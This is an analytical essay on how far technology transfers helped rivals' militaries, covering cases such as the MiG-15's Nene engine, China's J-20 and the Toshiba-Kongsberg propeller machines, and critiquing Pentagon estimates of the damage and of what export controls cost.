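The Soviets still wanted the grinders after being refused them for 11 years, which suggests that they had not found or built anything as good in the numbers they needed. This is real evidence that the grinders helped the Soviet bearing industry. The evidence that they improved missile accuracy is weaker. The missiles in question, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, began flight tests in 1972 and 1973, so Soviet engineers must have designed their original guidance systems before factories were using the new grinders. Later missiles could have used bearings made on them, but bearings are only one of many sources of error in a guidance system.

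Missiles also need few bearings compared with the output of a large factory. Suppose 1,000 missiles need 20 precision bearings each, and only one in 20 from the older Soviet machines is good enough (these figures are invented). The Soviets could make 400,000, test them all and keep the 20,000 that passed. That would be wasteful, but a superpower could afford it for its most important weapons. If so, the Bryant machines mostly saved money and time, and the missiles would have been about as accurate without them.

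The improvement in accuracy that critics attributed to the grinders may also have been smaller than they thought. In 1985 the CIA concluded that the SS-19 was considerably less accurate than earlier estimates had suggested. The grinders are still a good example of keystone equipment, but their military benefit is not well established.

### Stolen data and Chinese fighters

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that copying weapons has become much harder over the past 150 years. In their view, modern weapons have so many interacting parts that a copier must already have an advanced arms industry, and most of the necessary know-how is held in the collective experience of large organisations. They note that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch too high can spoil a stealth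 aircraft's low visibility to radar.

To test the theory, Gilli and Gilli compared Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany had only slightly more than a decade of experience building modern warships and limited access to British know-how, but it produced comparable ships within three to five years, helped by its steel and chemical industries. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets' guns were about equally accurate: 2.3 percent of German shells hit, compared with 2.45 percent of British shells.

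China had far more help. According to Gilli and Gilli, Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including stealth fighter designs. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999, and received training and licences from foreign manufacturers. But when its J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, it was easier to detect from the side and rear than the F-22. Its engines were also underpowered, although China had spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. At an air show in 2018, three of the four J-20s on display flew with Russian engines.

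This is good evidence that stolen files did not let China reproduce the F-22, but weaker evidence that the theft helped China little, because Gilli and Gilli mostly compare the J-20 with the American aircraft, not with what China would have built without the files. They point out that the J-20 took about 20 years to develop, as long as the F-22. But China started with experience largely limited to Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, so it might have taken longer without foreign help. If it would have needed 30 years alone, for example, the help saved it about 10.

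The cost comparison has similar problems. Gilli and Gilli put China's saving at 14 to 20 percent, but the figures they cite, $100–120 million for a J-20 and about $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 percent. These are also costs per aircraft, whereas stolen designs would save money mainly in research and development. Lower Chinese wages could account for much of the difference in production costs.

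In *Leapfrogs and Shortcuts*, Reynolds (2024) studied three cases of illegal transfers of American military technology to China between the 1980s and early 2010s and reached a partly different conclusion. She found that China never matched American performance but saved time and money in exchange for taking greater risks. The finding is tentative because it rests on only three cases, but it shows how an adversary can gain from acquired technology without matching the original.

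In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), the political scientist Robert Farley questioned the comparison between the *Dreadnought* and stealth aircraft. He argued that the *Dreadnought* recombined existing technologies, while stealth required research at the frontier. He suggested precision-guided weapons as a better modern parallel, and thought that China had mastered them more effectively than stealth. He added that many industrialised countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles, and that willing cooperation with a foreign manufacturer may spread technology better than hacking does.

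Gilli and Gilli replied, in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), that the type of innovation matters but the growth in complexity over 150 years matters more. Two cases are not enough to settle which matters more. Farley's objection is strongest for damage assessments involving missiles and drones, where a rival can gain a lot without matching the world's most complicated aircraft.

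China's aircraft have also improved considerably since 2019. By 2021 China was showing J-20s with Chinese engines, and in 2023 one reportedly flew with the more powerful engine that China had wanted from the start. By 2025 China had built more J-20s than the United States had built F-22s. It had also unveiled a second stealth fighter, the J-35A, and flown two new tailless combat aircraft. Gilli and Gilli had quoted experts who thought China was unlikely to narrow the engine gap soon, but its engine development moved faster than those experts expected.

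Fox News' *F-22 fighter jet, heat-seeking missile used to shoot down Chinese spy balloon* attributed "all" of the narrowing gap to intellectual property theft. That is hard to believe for engines, because China spent billions of dollars and many years of testing on them. Gilli and Gilli claimed only that China could not catch up cheaply and quickly by copying, not that it would fail, and the slow, expensive route it took is consistent with that. The thefts probably helped with some choices of shape, materials and tactics, but nobody has published an estimate of how many years they saved.

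### The Nene engine

Sometimes a country absorbs foreign technology quickly and builds a much better weapon with it. In September 1946 the British government approved the sale of Rolls-Royce jet engines to the Soviet Union. Rolls-Royce delivered 55, including 25 Nenes, which were among the most powerful jet engines in the world. Soviet engineers copied the Nene as the RD-45 and had it in production by 1948. The MiG-15, a fighter designed around the engine, first flew in December 1947 with an imported Nene and entered service in 1949.

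The MiG-15 appeared over Korea in November 1950 and outclassed the straight-winged jets flown by the United States and its allies. The Americans rushed their newest fighter, the F-86, to Korea the following month. After heavy losses in October 1951, they stopped sending B-29 bombers on daylight raids into areas where MiGs were active. These changes in American deployments and tactics are unusually clear evidence of the jet's military effect.

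The MiG-15 also benefited from swept wings, which drew on German wartime research, and from a good Soviet design team. But the Nene gave about 5,000 pounds of thrust, more than twice as much as the German jet engines the Soviets were already copying. Soviet designers' own engines reached comparable thrust in tests by around 1950 but were not ready for mass production. The Nene therefore probably saved the Soviets a few years. As with the first Soviet bomb, those years mattered more because a war broke out during them.

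The Soviets absorbed the technology quickly, partly because they had complete, working engines to fly and take apart. The Nene's centrifugal compressor, which flings air outwards with a single large rotor, was also simpler to make than the many rows of small blades in most later jet engines. Vladimir Klimov, whose bureau copied the Nene, had spent the 1930s developing Soviet engines from a French design. Soviet factories had built piston engines in huge numbers during the war and had also begun making jets. The Soviets still had trouble with the heat-resistant alloy in the turbine blades, but they largely knew how to build the rest of the engine.

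Soviet designers already had the wings and airframe for a fast fighter but lacked a powerful enough engine, so the Nene engine removed their main obstacle. China's stealth programme lacked several things, including engines, coatings and software, and no single theft could supply them all.

Gilli and Gilli count Stalin's Soviet Union among the countries that could easily copy foreign weapons, so the Soviet copying of the Nene jet engine fits their theory that copying was easier in the past. It also fits Farley's point about willing sellers, since Soviet engineers visited Rolls-Royce during the negotiations and did not have to smuggle the engines out.

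### When to expect a large uplift

A rival gains little if its industry is too weak to use a technology, and little if its industry is strong enough to develop the same thing soon. The largest gains should go to countries in between. The basic formula shows this with invented figures for an item that would save five years:

| Rival's industry | Chance it absorbs the item | Chance it had no equivalent coming | Expected gain |
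|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 90% | 0.45 years |
| Capable, with one important gap | 60% | 60% | 1.8 years |
| Strong | 90% | 20% | 0.9 years |

The Soviet jet industry of 1946 belongs in the middle row. The Stasi study suggests the peak may be closer to the strong end than these figures indicate, since stolen information helped East German industries most where they were already near Western productivity.

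Analysts should also compare how long a rival needs to absorb a technology with how long it will remain militarily useful, which can be much longer than its commercial life. If a rival needs five years to absorb a chip that will be obsolete in four, its copy will never be up to date, although it may still be good enough for a weapon. A jet engine or machine tool that stays useful for 15 years leaves the rival plenty of time to benefit.

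The gain also depends on whether the rival plans to use the item as delivered or reproduce it. Equipment that works as delivered can help within months, even in a country that could never make it, but only for as long as the owner can get spare parts and replacements. Reproducing a design takes longer and may fail, but success gives the rival a supply that no embargo can cut off. If the seller also sends engineers to teach the buyer's staff, as with a turnkey factory, the buyer absorbs the technology faster and is more likely to succeed.

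The uplift is probably small when the rival obtains only documents, the system has many closely connected parts, and the rival has built nothing similar. Even then, the documents may help it counter the original system, as the F-18 papers helped the Soviets.

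## From machine tools to quieter submarines: the Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In 1983 and 1984, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly supplied the Soviet Union with advanced machines for cutting ships' propellers. The machines were keystone equipment, so the Soviets could benefit from them without learning to copy them. When the sale became public in 1987, American politicians and defence officials said it had made Soviet submarines much harder to find. There is good evidence that the machines were delivered, but the evidence for their effect on submarines is much weaker.

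Soviet trade officials went looking for computer-controlled milling machines in autumn 1979, according to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a Norwegian study of the affair (Wicken 1988). Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, agreed to supply four that could move along nine axes at once. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state arms maker, agreed to supply the electronic controllers that guided them, for about $2 million. CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls, allowed only two axes. Both companies told their governments they were exporting a simpler, permitted model.

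King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) puts the price of the four nine-axis machines at $17.4 million. It also describes a second deal, from April 1983, for four smaller five-axis machines costing $10.7 million, which Toshiba Machine disguised as drilling equipment. Technicians installed two of the nine-axis machines in Leningrad by December 1983 and the other two later. The five-axis machines were all running by late 1984.

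Accounts differ on when the United States found out. Merton says 1982, but the Soviets did not yet have the machines then. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), written for the CIA's in-house journal by an analyst whose name the agency has withheld, dates the first intelligence to early or mid-1986. Japan denied the charge that year and again in early 1987. In the first half of 1987 Norway admitted its part, and Japan did so by July.

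### From propeller to detection range

The alleged damage depends on a chain of effects in which better machine tools cut better propellers, those propellers make less noise, the quieter submarines can come closer before anyone hears them, and the West has to spend more to find them.

The link between machining and noise is well founded. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) explains that a propeller makes noise as its blades pass through the uneven wake behind the hull. A computer-controlled machine can precisely reproduce a mathematically defined blade shape and avoid small flaws that would add noise.

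American politicians claimed that the machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its former level. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO could once hear these submarines from 200 miles away but now from only 10 (Wrubel 1989, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*).

The second claim does not necessarily follow from the first. Engineers measure noise in decibels, and every 10 decibels is a tenfold change in sound power. If "a twentieth" refers to power, the cut is 13 decibels (10 × log₁₀ 20). If sound spreads equally in all directions and the water absorbs none of it, its intensity falls with the square of the distance. With the same listening equipment and background noise, the detection range then shrinks by a factor of the square root of 20, or about 4.5. A submarine once audible at 200 miles would be audible at about 45 miles.

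The range would shrink by the full factor of 20, to Helms's 10 miles, if the sound stayed trapped in a layer of water and spread only sideways, so that its intensity was inversely proportional to distance. Real conditions vary with depth, temperature and the seabed, so no single pair of ranges describes them all. Even a drop to 45 miles would be a serious loss, because the sensor would cover only a twentieth of the area it covered before.

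The bigger problem is that engines, pumps and water flowing past the hull also make noise. For a new propeller alone to cut a submarine's total sound power to a twentieth, the old one would have to have made at least 95 percent of the noise. If it made half, a perfectly silent replacement would reduce the total by 3 decibels and the detection range from 200 miles to about 140.

Wicken thought that machinery was the main source of noise. He inferred this partly from indirect evidence, the Norwegian defence chief's view in 1985 that diesel submarines, whose machinery is easier to insulate, had already become too quiet for passive sonar, which only listens. Sonar operators also listen for steady tones at particular frequencies, so the beat of a propeller's blades can reveal a submarine even if it adds little to the total noise. A better propeller could therefore matter more than its share of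 the sound power suggests, but it still seems unlikely that the propeller alone accounted for a twentyfold reduction.

### The timing test

If the machines made Soviet submarines quieter, the improvement should have come after the machines started work. Much of it came earlier.

| Date | Soviet submarines | Propeller machines |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Navy puts more emphasis on quieting | French firm apparently sells milling machines |
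| 1979 | Quieter Victor III class in service | Search for new suppliers begins |
| 1981 | Oscar class appears | Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg agree to supply nine-axis machines |
| 1983 | Typhoon class appears | First two nine-axis machines in place by December |
| 1984 | First Sierra and Akula launched by mid-year | Nine-axis machines fully tested in autumn; five-axis machines running by late in the year |

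Kumagai, the former Moscow manager of the trading company that arranged the deal, gave the date for the full testing in The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan disputes US view of damage done by Toshiba sale*. He had accompanied Toshiba's technicians as an interpreter. The naval analyst Norman Polmar told the same newspaper that the machines were "highly unlikely" to have helped quiet the Sierra and Akula classes, because the first submarines were already in the water. The case is even clearer for the Victor III, which had numerous quieting features and entered service in 1979, four years before the first Toshiba machine was in place, according to the National Security Journal's *Russia's Victor III-Class Submarine Had Just 1 Mission*.

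The test is decisive for hulls and machinery, because designers settle most of their features years before launch. It is less decisive for propellers, because a navy can replace one on an existing submarine. Wicken reports a story, which circulated in Washington, that American submarines followed a noisy Soviet boat into port and found it much quieter when it came out. If the story is true, the comparison could reveal the effect of a new propeller, because most of the boat stayed the same. But the published story does not identify the boat or the date, and the shipyard could have remounted the machinery during the same visit.

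The machines' locations are also uncertain. Kumagai said that two of the nine-axis machines went to Leningrad's Baltic Shipyard, which built only surface ships, and he believed that the other two went to the nearby United Admiralty yard, which built submarines. King's College London places all four at the Baltic yard but notes that their location was later disputed. Propellers can be moved between yards, so even if all four machines were at the Baltic yard, a military use would not be ruled out.

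By June 1987, American officials had changed their minds and thought the Soviets used the five-axis machines for submarines and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers, according to a Japanese newspaper report cited by Wrubel. The nine-axis machines, the best-known part of the sale, may therefore have contributed little to submarine quieting, and the five-axis machines that did contribute started work even later.

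### Other reasons Soviet submarines became quieter

Soviet engineers had been reducing submarine noise since the second half of the 1960s. Wicken cites an estimate from Norway's defence research establishment that many small changes halved the noise every three years. At that rate, a twentyfold reduction takes about 13 years, so the Soviet submarines of 1984 would have been about a twentieth as noisy as those of 1971 without any help from Toshiba. The estimate is rough, and that pace might not have continued, because once engineers have quieted the loudest machinery, they may need better propellers to reduce noise further. But an assessment that attributes the whole difference between old and new submarines to the machine tools ignores the progress Soviet engineers were already making.

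According to Polmar, Soviet builders had also put engines and auxiliary machines on mountings that muffled sound and vibration, and had reduced the noise of reactor coolant pumps and of water passing the hull. Melvyn Paisley, the US Navy's research chief, said that Soviet advances in quieting, hulls, speed and diving depth were "by and large not stolen or bought from the United States". He made exceptions for acoustics and production technology, and the Toshiba machines were production technology.

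Possible earlier French sales make the baseline even harder to establish. According to Time, a law firm working for Toshiba found that the Soviets had tried to buy advanced milling machines from Toshiba Machine in the mid-1970s. Toshiba Machine refused, and the French firm Ratier-Forest apparently filled the order. Toshiba's employees said they saw French machines in the Soviet Union in 1983. Toshiba had an obvious interest in shifting the blame, but if the findings were right, the Soviets already had some of the capability that critics attributed to the later Toshiba sale.

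An American official replied that the submarines "started to get silent only after the Toshiba stuff went in", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. The Victor III is a counterexample. A better reply is that the Soviets would not have taken so much trouble to buy Japanese machines if the French ones had been good enough or plentiful enough.

The other main explanation is espionage by John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer whose spy ring sold naval secrets to the Soviets for 17 years until his arrest in 1985. That June, almost two years before the public heard about the propeller machines, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the Soviets had begun concentrating on quieter submarines about a decade earlier. Intelligence officials suspected that the Soviets had learned from Walker's information how vulnerable their missile submarines were.

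Senior officials disagreed about how much to blame Walker. John Lehman, the Navy secretary, said in 1987 that Walker's ring was responsible "in no small measure" for the Soviets' learning the secrets of quiet submarines. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger emphasized the milling machines more.

The two explanations are partly complementary. Walker could tell the Soviets that the Americans were tracking their submarines by sound, but he could not give them the means to make quieter propellers. Wrubel thought Walker's warning had led the Soviets to seek the machines. If so, the espionage and the sale contributed to the same improvement, and adding separate damage estimates for each would count part of it twice.

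Walker's ring also revealed the locations and capabilities of US underwater listening equipment. A Soviet captain could use that information to avoid detection even if his submarine was no quieter than before. The US Navy's growing difficulty in finding Soviet submarines is therefore not enough to show how much quieter they had become.

### Where the damage figures came from

Published estimates of the damage ran from $1 billion to $100 billion. They differ mainly because they assume different responses by the United States.

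At the low end, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly wrote in *Ripped Off by the Japanese* that the sale would add $1 billion to the American defence budget. Wrubel cites a newspaper estimate that modifying American detection equipment to hear the quieter submarines could cost more than $10 billion. An anonymous Pentagon source told The Christian Science Monitor about a secret assessment in which the Defense Intelligence Agency and Naval Intelligence estimated that the Soviets had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that counteracting this would cost $25–30 billion over 15 to 20 years.

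Merton's explanation of the $30 billion figure, that the United States would have to replace its entire nuclear submarine fleet, does not fit the fleet's size very well. Wrubel counts 96 attack submarines and 37 missile submarines. A digest by the Naval Submarine League, an American association that promotes submarines, reports a congressional analyst's estimate that the Navy's planned Seawolf submarines would cost about $1 billion each after the first few. At that price, $30 billion would buy 30 of them, the number the analyst believed the Navy wanted by the end of the century. Congressman Duncan Hunter also argued for spending $30 billion on 30 new submarines within ten years, according to WordDisk's *Toshiba Kongsberg scandal*, a copy of a Wikipedia article.

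King's College London does not say where the $100 billion figure comes from. Replacing all 96 attack submarines at $1 billion each would cost $96 billion, so the figure may come from a similar calculation, but this is only a guess.

Every version of the $30 billion figure counts the cost of restoring the American lead as damage from one sale. But the Navy began designing the Seawolf before it knew about the machines. Wicken reports that the United States spent or budgeted $15 billion for research on new ways of detecting submarines between 1983 and 1987, so much of this work was also under way before the discovery. The countermeasure cost of the sale is only what the United States would not have spent without it, and nobody published an estimate of that.

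*The Toshiba Case* shows why few people in Washington had much reason to look for a lower damage estimate. The CIA analyst wrote that many people in the Defense Department "used and leaked our information" to argue for sharp increases in spending on submarines and ways to hunt them. The larger damage estimates were made up of those same purchases. Some members of Congress used the material to add to the anger at Japan that the trade deficit had already caused. Congress also considered bills that would have made Japan and Norway pay compensation, which gave the bills' supporters another reason to prefer a high number.

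The State Department's interest changed during the affair. Early on, senior officials wanted to press Japan to improve its export controls. They asked the CIA to bypass the department's intelligence bureau and Japan desk so they could use the evidence sooner. Later, when the evidence was strengthening Congress's case for sanctions that the administration opposed, the same officials insisted that all analysis reflect the agreed view of the whole intelligence community. The analyst believed they knew this would slow the analysis down.

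In August 1987, the CIA found evidence, which the analyst called strong but not conclusive, that Toshiba's parent company was involved in separate transfers of microelectronics. Officials in Washington and Tokyo complained, and pressure on the agency to revise its assessment peaked in March 1988. The agency did not change its analysis, and Congress passed sanctions that August.

The article is one participant's recollection, and its author had a reputation to defend. But it describes pressure to promote the evidence as well as pressure to weaken it. The author was mainly defending the evidence that the companies had made illegal sales, and the released text does not estimate how much quieter any submarine became. Policymakers could therefore cite solid intelligence about the sale as though it also supported their much less certain claims about its effects.

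Japan had its own reasons to play down the harm. The US Senate had voted 92 to 5 to ban imports of Toshiba products for up to five years, and the company's US sales exceeded $2 billion a year. Still, a US Defense Intelligence Agency officer told The Christian Science Monitor that Japanese specialists in submarine hunting also doubted that the machines had contributed significantly.

### The case that the harm was real

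The best argument that the machine tools did serious harm is that they let the Soviets make more quiet propellers. Wicken found that Norwegian and American experts seemed to agree that Soviet industry could already make good, quiet propellers by finishing them by hand. Hand finishing was slow and did not produce enough of them. The Norwegian government, which had an interest in playing down the damage, accepted that the new machines would let the Soviets quiet their fleet of about 300 submarines much faster.

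Suppose, with invented figures, that hand finishing produced 10 quiet propellers a year and the machines raised this to 40. Fitting one to each of 300 submarines would then take seven and a half years instead of 30. That difference could matter a great deal in a war, even if the machines made no propeller quieter than the best hand-finished one.

The Soviets were also unlikely to waste the machines. They had wanted such equipment since the 1970s and had asked for Kongsberg's controllers. The deal included training, plus five years of service and spare parts. Kumagai recalled that Soviet technicians watched each day's work at the Baltic yard, repeated it nearby at night and came back exhausted in the morning. The U.S. Naval Institute noted that one or two machines could make enough propellers to affect the naval balance, and that the US Navy had reportedly spent heavily on similar tools.

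Even Polmar, who was sceptical about the early submarines, thought the machines would "cause lots of problems" in the long run by producing good propellers more quickly and cheaply, and perhaps making them quieter. A few decibels can matter more between two quiet submarines than between a noisy one and a quiet one, because they may determine which crew hears the other first. The later Akulas combined quieter machinery with better propellers, and American forces found them much harder to follow than earlier Soviet submarines.

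However, the Soviet fleet as a whole did not become quiet quickly. Western military experts attributed more of the improvement to new classes of submarine than to changes in old ones, and the new boats spread slowly through the fleet. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Deploy New Nuclear Sub* reported the first Akula in the Soviet Northern Fleet several years after the first Akula was launched, when the Soviets had already deployed three in the Pacific. If propellers had been the main obstacle, the Soviets could have refitted older submarines much sooner. Noisy machinery deep inside those boats was probably harder to fix.

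The assessment's "seven to ten years" is therefore a plausible estimate of progress in making propellers, but not of progress in making submarines quiet. Shipyard records showing which machine cut each propeller, together with sonar recordings of the same submarines before and after a refit, would allow a much better estimate. The US Navy presumably has some of the recordings.

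## Putting a price on the loss

Estimates of the damage from the Toshiba affair alone differed a hundredfold. In February 1985 the US Defense Department published a study, *Assessing the Effect of Technology Transfer on U.S./Western Security*, that tried to put a price on dozens of exports at once. Politicians already spoke as if the sums were huge. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, Senator William Armstrong complained that the American economy was "groaning under the strain of financing two military budgets", its own and much of the Soviet Union's. A 1987 National Academies panel called the Pentagon study the only major attempt so far to quantify the benefits of export controls.

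### How the Pentagon reached its figures

As the panel described it, the study started from about 2,000 applications for export licences. Military and technical experts picked 79 that they thought involved important, state-of-the-art technology that would be easy to copy. Most were refused applications from 1983 and 1984 to sell directly to the Soviet bloc. The experts then estimated what would have happened over 13 years if the government had approved them and the Soviets had exploited the technology. The last two columns below divide their totals by 13 years and by 79 applications.

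| | Over 13 years | Per year | Per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet savings | $6.6–13.3 billion | $0.5–1.0 billion | $84–168 million |
| Added US and allied defence spending | $7.3–14.6 billion | $0.6–1.1 billion | $92–185 million |

Adding the two rows together would probably count some of the harm twice. Money the Soviets save hurts the West only if they spend it on something the West has to counter, and the second row may already include the cost of countering it. The high figure in each row is about twice the low one, and allied spending is about 10 percent above Soviet savings in both the low and high estimates. These regular ratios suggest that the analysts scaled a few rough judgements up and down, but nobody can tell without seeing their working.

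The Farewell documents offer a rough check on the Pentagon's estimate. The National Academies panel reported that the two ministries with the largest savings in research costs, aviation and defence industry, together saved the equivalent of $800 million from 1976 to 1980, or $160 million a year. Even if all 12 industrial ministries had matched their average, everything the Soviets collected across the West would have saved them $960 million a year. The Pentagon's experts expected 79 more items to save at least half that amount on top. The comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet figures probably leave out capital costs and the experts chose the 79 items for their importance. Even so, the Pentagon's low estimate looks high.

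### The panel's objections

The panel complained that the study's analysts had ignored other suppliers, and for some goods, counting those suppliers would have changed the estimate greatly. According to the Multinational Monitor (1987), Caterpillar, an American maker of construction machinery, had 85 percent of the Soviet market in 1978 but about 15 percent in 1984. The Japanese firm Komatsu picked up most of those sales while Caterpillar waited for licences. An analyst who ignored Komatsu would have concluded that the controls kept all those machines out of the Soviet Union. The objection applies less to the 79 items, which were more advanced than construction machinery and presumably had fewer suppliers, but at least one of them very likely had a substitute.

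The analysts had also ignored absorption. The experts partly made up for this by choosing items that looked easy to copy, but Soviet chipmakers stayed years behind even with plenty of American chips to work from.

The study also assumed that refusing a licence kept the technology out of Soviet hands. The panel thought this unrealistic for many technologies, and less realistic each year. By the Soviets' own estimate, about 70 percent of the Western items they sought and obtained were under export controls, and that share stayed the same when the West tightened its controls in the early 1980s. The controls still had some effect. Intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets paid at least twice the market price for illegally acquired dual-use technology, and the Soviets met only about a third of their requirements in a given year.

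So a refusal often only delays the acquisition. If the savings had built up evenly over the 13 years, and the Soviets had got each item some other way after three years, the refusals would have cost them 3/13 of the low estimate, or about $1.5 billion instead of $6.6 billion.

The experts only partly explained their criteria and assumptions. Without the underlying data, outsiders can't check whether a handful of items account for most of the total, as a few "very valuable" items did in the Stasi's files.

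The study's best-known number is also its weakest. The study asserted that the costs of the whole Soviet acquisition programme were much higher, "perhaps $20-50 billion per year", but the panel found nothing in the text to support this. The figure is 18 to 89 times the yearly allied spending that the experts attributed to the 79 applications. If it covers the whole programme, it also includes espionage, which export licensing does not stop.

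Five months after the panel published its objection, *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* (Lichenstein, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, repeated the figure as the Pentagon's estimate of the burden on Western defence budgets. It gave one example, the cost of offsetting Soviet improvements in defences against cruise missiles, which it put at $2 billion in the first year and $30 billion over time. Even if that is right, it would take ten such programmes, all in their first year, to reach the bottom of the range.

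### Adding the missing discounts

The table uses the basic formula to show how much the omissions could matter. It multiplies the low estimate of Soviet savings, $6.6 billion, by the probability that the Soviets would have absorbed the technology and the probability that they had no other way to get an equivalent. Both probabilities are invented.

| Chance of absorption | No equivalent: 100% | No equivalent: 60% | No equivalent: 30% |
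|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $6.6 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 60% | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 30% | $2.0 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |

The top left cell is the Pentagon's low estimate. The middle cell is about $180 million a year. The study's range, from $6.6 billion to $13.3 billion, allows for a twofold error by the experts, but the two factors they left out can change the answer 11-fold. The estimate of allied spending shrinks in the same way, because the allies don't have to counter an improvement the Soviets never managed to make.

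Average discounts like these can also be too large. If one item accounted for half the value and only an American company made it, the true figure would be closer to the Pentagon's. To check, an analyst would have to go through the 79 items one at a time. Another part of the government was supposed to be doing roughly this for controlled goods.

### Foreign availability assessments

Foreign availability means that the rival can buy an equivalent item from a supplier outside the controls. *The Department of Defense's Role in Free-World Export Licensing* recounts that Congress amended the law in 1977 to require the government to lift controls on such items unless the president decided that national security required keeping them. The Commerce Department assessed claims of foreign availability and had to consult the Defense Department.

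GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), a review by Congress's auditors, lists the four conditions. The foreign item had to be of comparable quality, available in practice to the Soviet bloc, not subject to American export controls, and in large enough supply to meet the bloc's military needs. Commerce officials gathered evidence from product brochures, trade publications, manufacturers, users and intelligence agencies, and visited foreign factories and trade fairs.

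American rules still include a similar test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* (2007) lists function, technological approach and performance among the criteria for comparable quality. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) allows companies to submit foreign catalogues, photographs and eyewitness depositions, and the Bureau also accepts advertisements showing that an item is on sale in the country concerned.

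In the 1980s, foreign availability assessments rarely changed a decision. GAO found that by July 1987 Commerce had begun 35 and finished nine. Two of the nine led Commerce to lift controls, one on automatic saws for cutting silicon wafers and the other on a type of infrared laser detector. In three more, Commerce decided that the existing rules did not require a licence. In the other four, it found no foreign availability. The finished assessments took 16 months on average, against a standard of 90 days, and one unfinished assessment had been open for almost four years. Commerce lifted controls on a few more items over the following months.

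Commerce struggled to get information about foreign products, and it was reluctant to publish a finding that the Defense Department disputed. Commerce officials told GAO that Defense often disputed findings that an item was available but had never disputed a finding that one was unavailable. Defense asked the president to keep the controls anyway in four cases, and he declined in at least three.

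The delays could cost companies sales. One company told the National Academies panel that the government took 910 days to approve its application to sell a $450,000 magnetic resonance spectrometer to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. In the meantime, a German competitor sold several similar machines to customers in the bloc.

These findings are a poor guide to the baseline, even when officials reached them carefully. The test is all or nothing, so an item counts as unavailable even if a rival can buy half of what it needs, or a slightly worse version. The test also excludes smuggled American goods and, under the 2007 rules, goods that a country could ordinarily get only with a licence from a government that cooperates with the controls. Limits like these may explain why Commerce found no foreign availability for Winchester disk drives, although the panel noted that several countries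 made small ones by the million. A negative finding therefore does not establish whether the Soviets could get the item.

The success rate can't serve as a general discount either. Companies and technical advisory committees prompted 17 of the 35 assessments, and they had little reason to ask about goods that only Americans made. Few companies seem to use the procedure now. In an undated notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, the Bureau of Industry and Security expected only two respondents, each spending 255 hours on the paperwork.

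### What the controls cost

The panel also wanted to know what the controls cost the United States and hired William Finan, an economic consultant, to estimate it. His *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* put the cost in 1985 at $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs. Finan compared the American system with one in which all the CoCom countries applied the same rules, so his figure covers only the cost of American controls being broader, slower and stricter than those of the allies, not the full cost of having controls.

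| Component | Cost in 1985 |
|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | $5.9 billion |
| Lost exports to the Soviet bloc | $1.4 billion |
| Companies' administrative costs | $0.5 billion |
| Reduced research spending | $0.5 billion |
| Value of refused licences | $0.5 billion |
| Lost profits | $0.5 billion |

Finan's main evidence came from exports of laboratory instruments. In April 1984 the Commerce Department freed about half the instrument categories from licensing, then reimposed controls on many of them eight months later. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial output, analysts found that exports rose about 7 percent above their expected level when the department lifted the controls and fell 12 percent below it when the department restored them.

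Finan assumed a typical loss of 10 percent and applied it to all individually licensed exports to allied countries except Canada. For other Western destinations, he adjusted the rate according to how severely he thought the controls affected them. He assumed that the loss rate was half as high for exports under bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, and a tenth as high for exports needing no specific approval. To estimate the jobs lost, he multiplied the $7.3 billion of lost exports by 25,800 jobs per billion dollars.

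This is better evidence than the Pentagon offered, because the instrument figures come from real trade and Finan published his steps. But he extrapolated from one industry to some $62 billion of licensed exports. Using 7 or 12 percent instead of 10 would have made the largest component $4.1 billion or $7.1 billion. The half and the tenth are his own judgements.

The total also counts some money twice. Companies fund research from sales and earn their profits on them, so the lost exports already include part of the research and profit components. The refused licences don't fit the comparison well either, since allies applying the same rules would have refused some of those sales too.

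The larger problem is that lost sales overstate the loss to the economy. Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, a study for Congress, explained that the workers and factories behind a lost export usually go on to make something else, though less profitably. He guessed from other trade restrictions that the economy loses between 5 and 35 percent of the value of the lost exports. Applied to Finan's $7.3 billion, that range gives a loss of $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion. The figure of 188,000 jobs similarly overstates the effect on total employment if many of those workers would have found other jobs.

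Finan thought his estimate was too low because it left out long-term damage, such as customers who stop trusting American suppliers. Of 170 companies the panel surveyed, 38 percent said existing customers had told them they would prefer to switch to non-American suppliers to avoid the controls. Those companies had an interest in the answer, and some of the customers may only have been complaining. But lost customers are a real cost that a one-year estimate would mostly miss. American satellite makers later made a similar argument about their own lost sales.

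### Perle's attack

Richard Perle, the assistant defense secretary whose office oversaw export controls, dismissed the panel's work as comments by "largely interested parties" and said it contained many "unproven assertions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The panel included executives from Hewlett-Packard and General Electric, but its chairman, Lew Allen, was a former Air Force chief of staff. Another member, Bobby Inman, had helped start the push for stricter controls in 1982 by releasing a CIA report on the "hemorrhage" of American technology.

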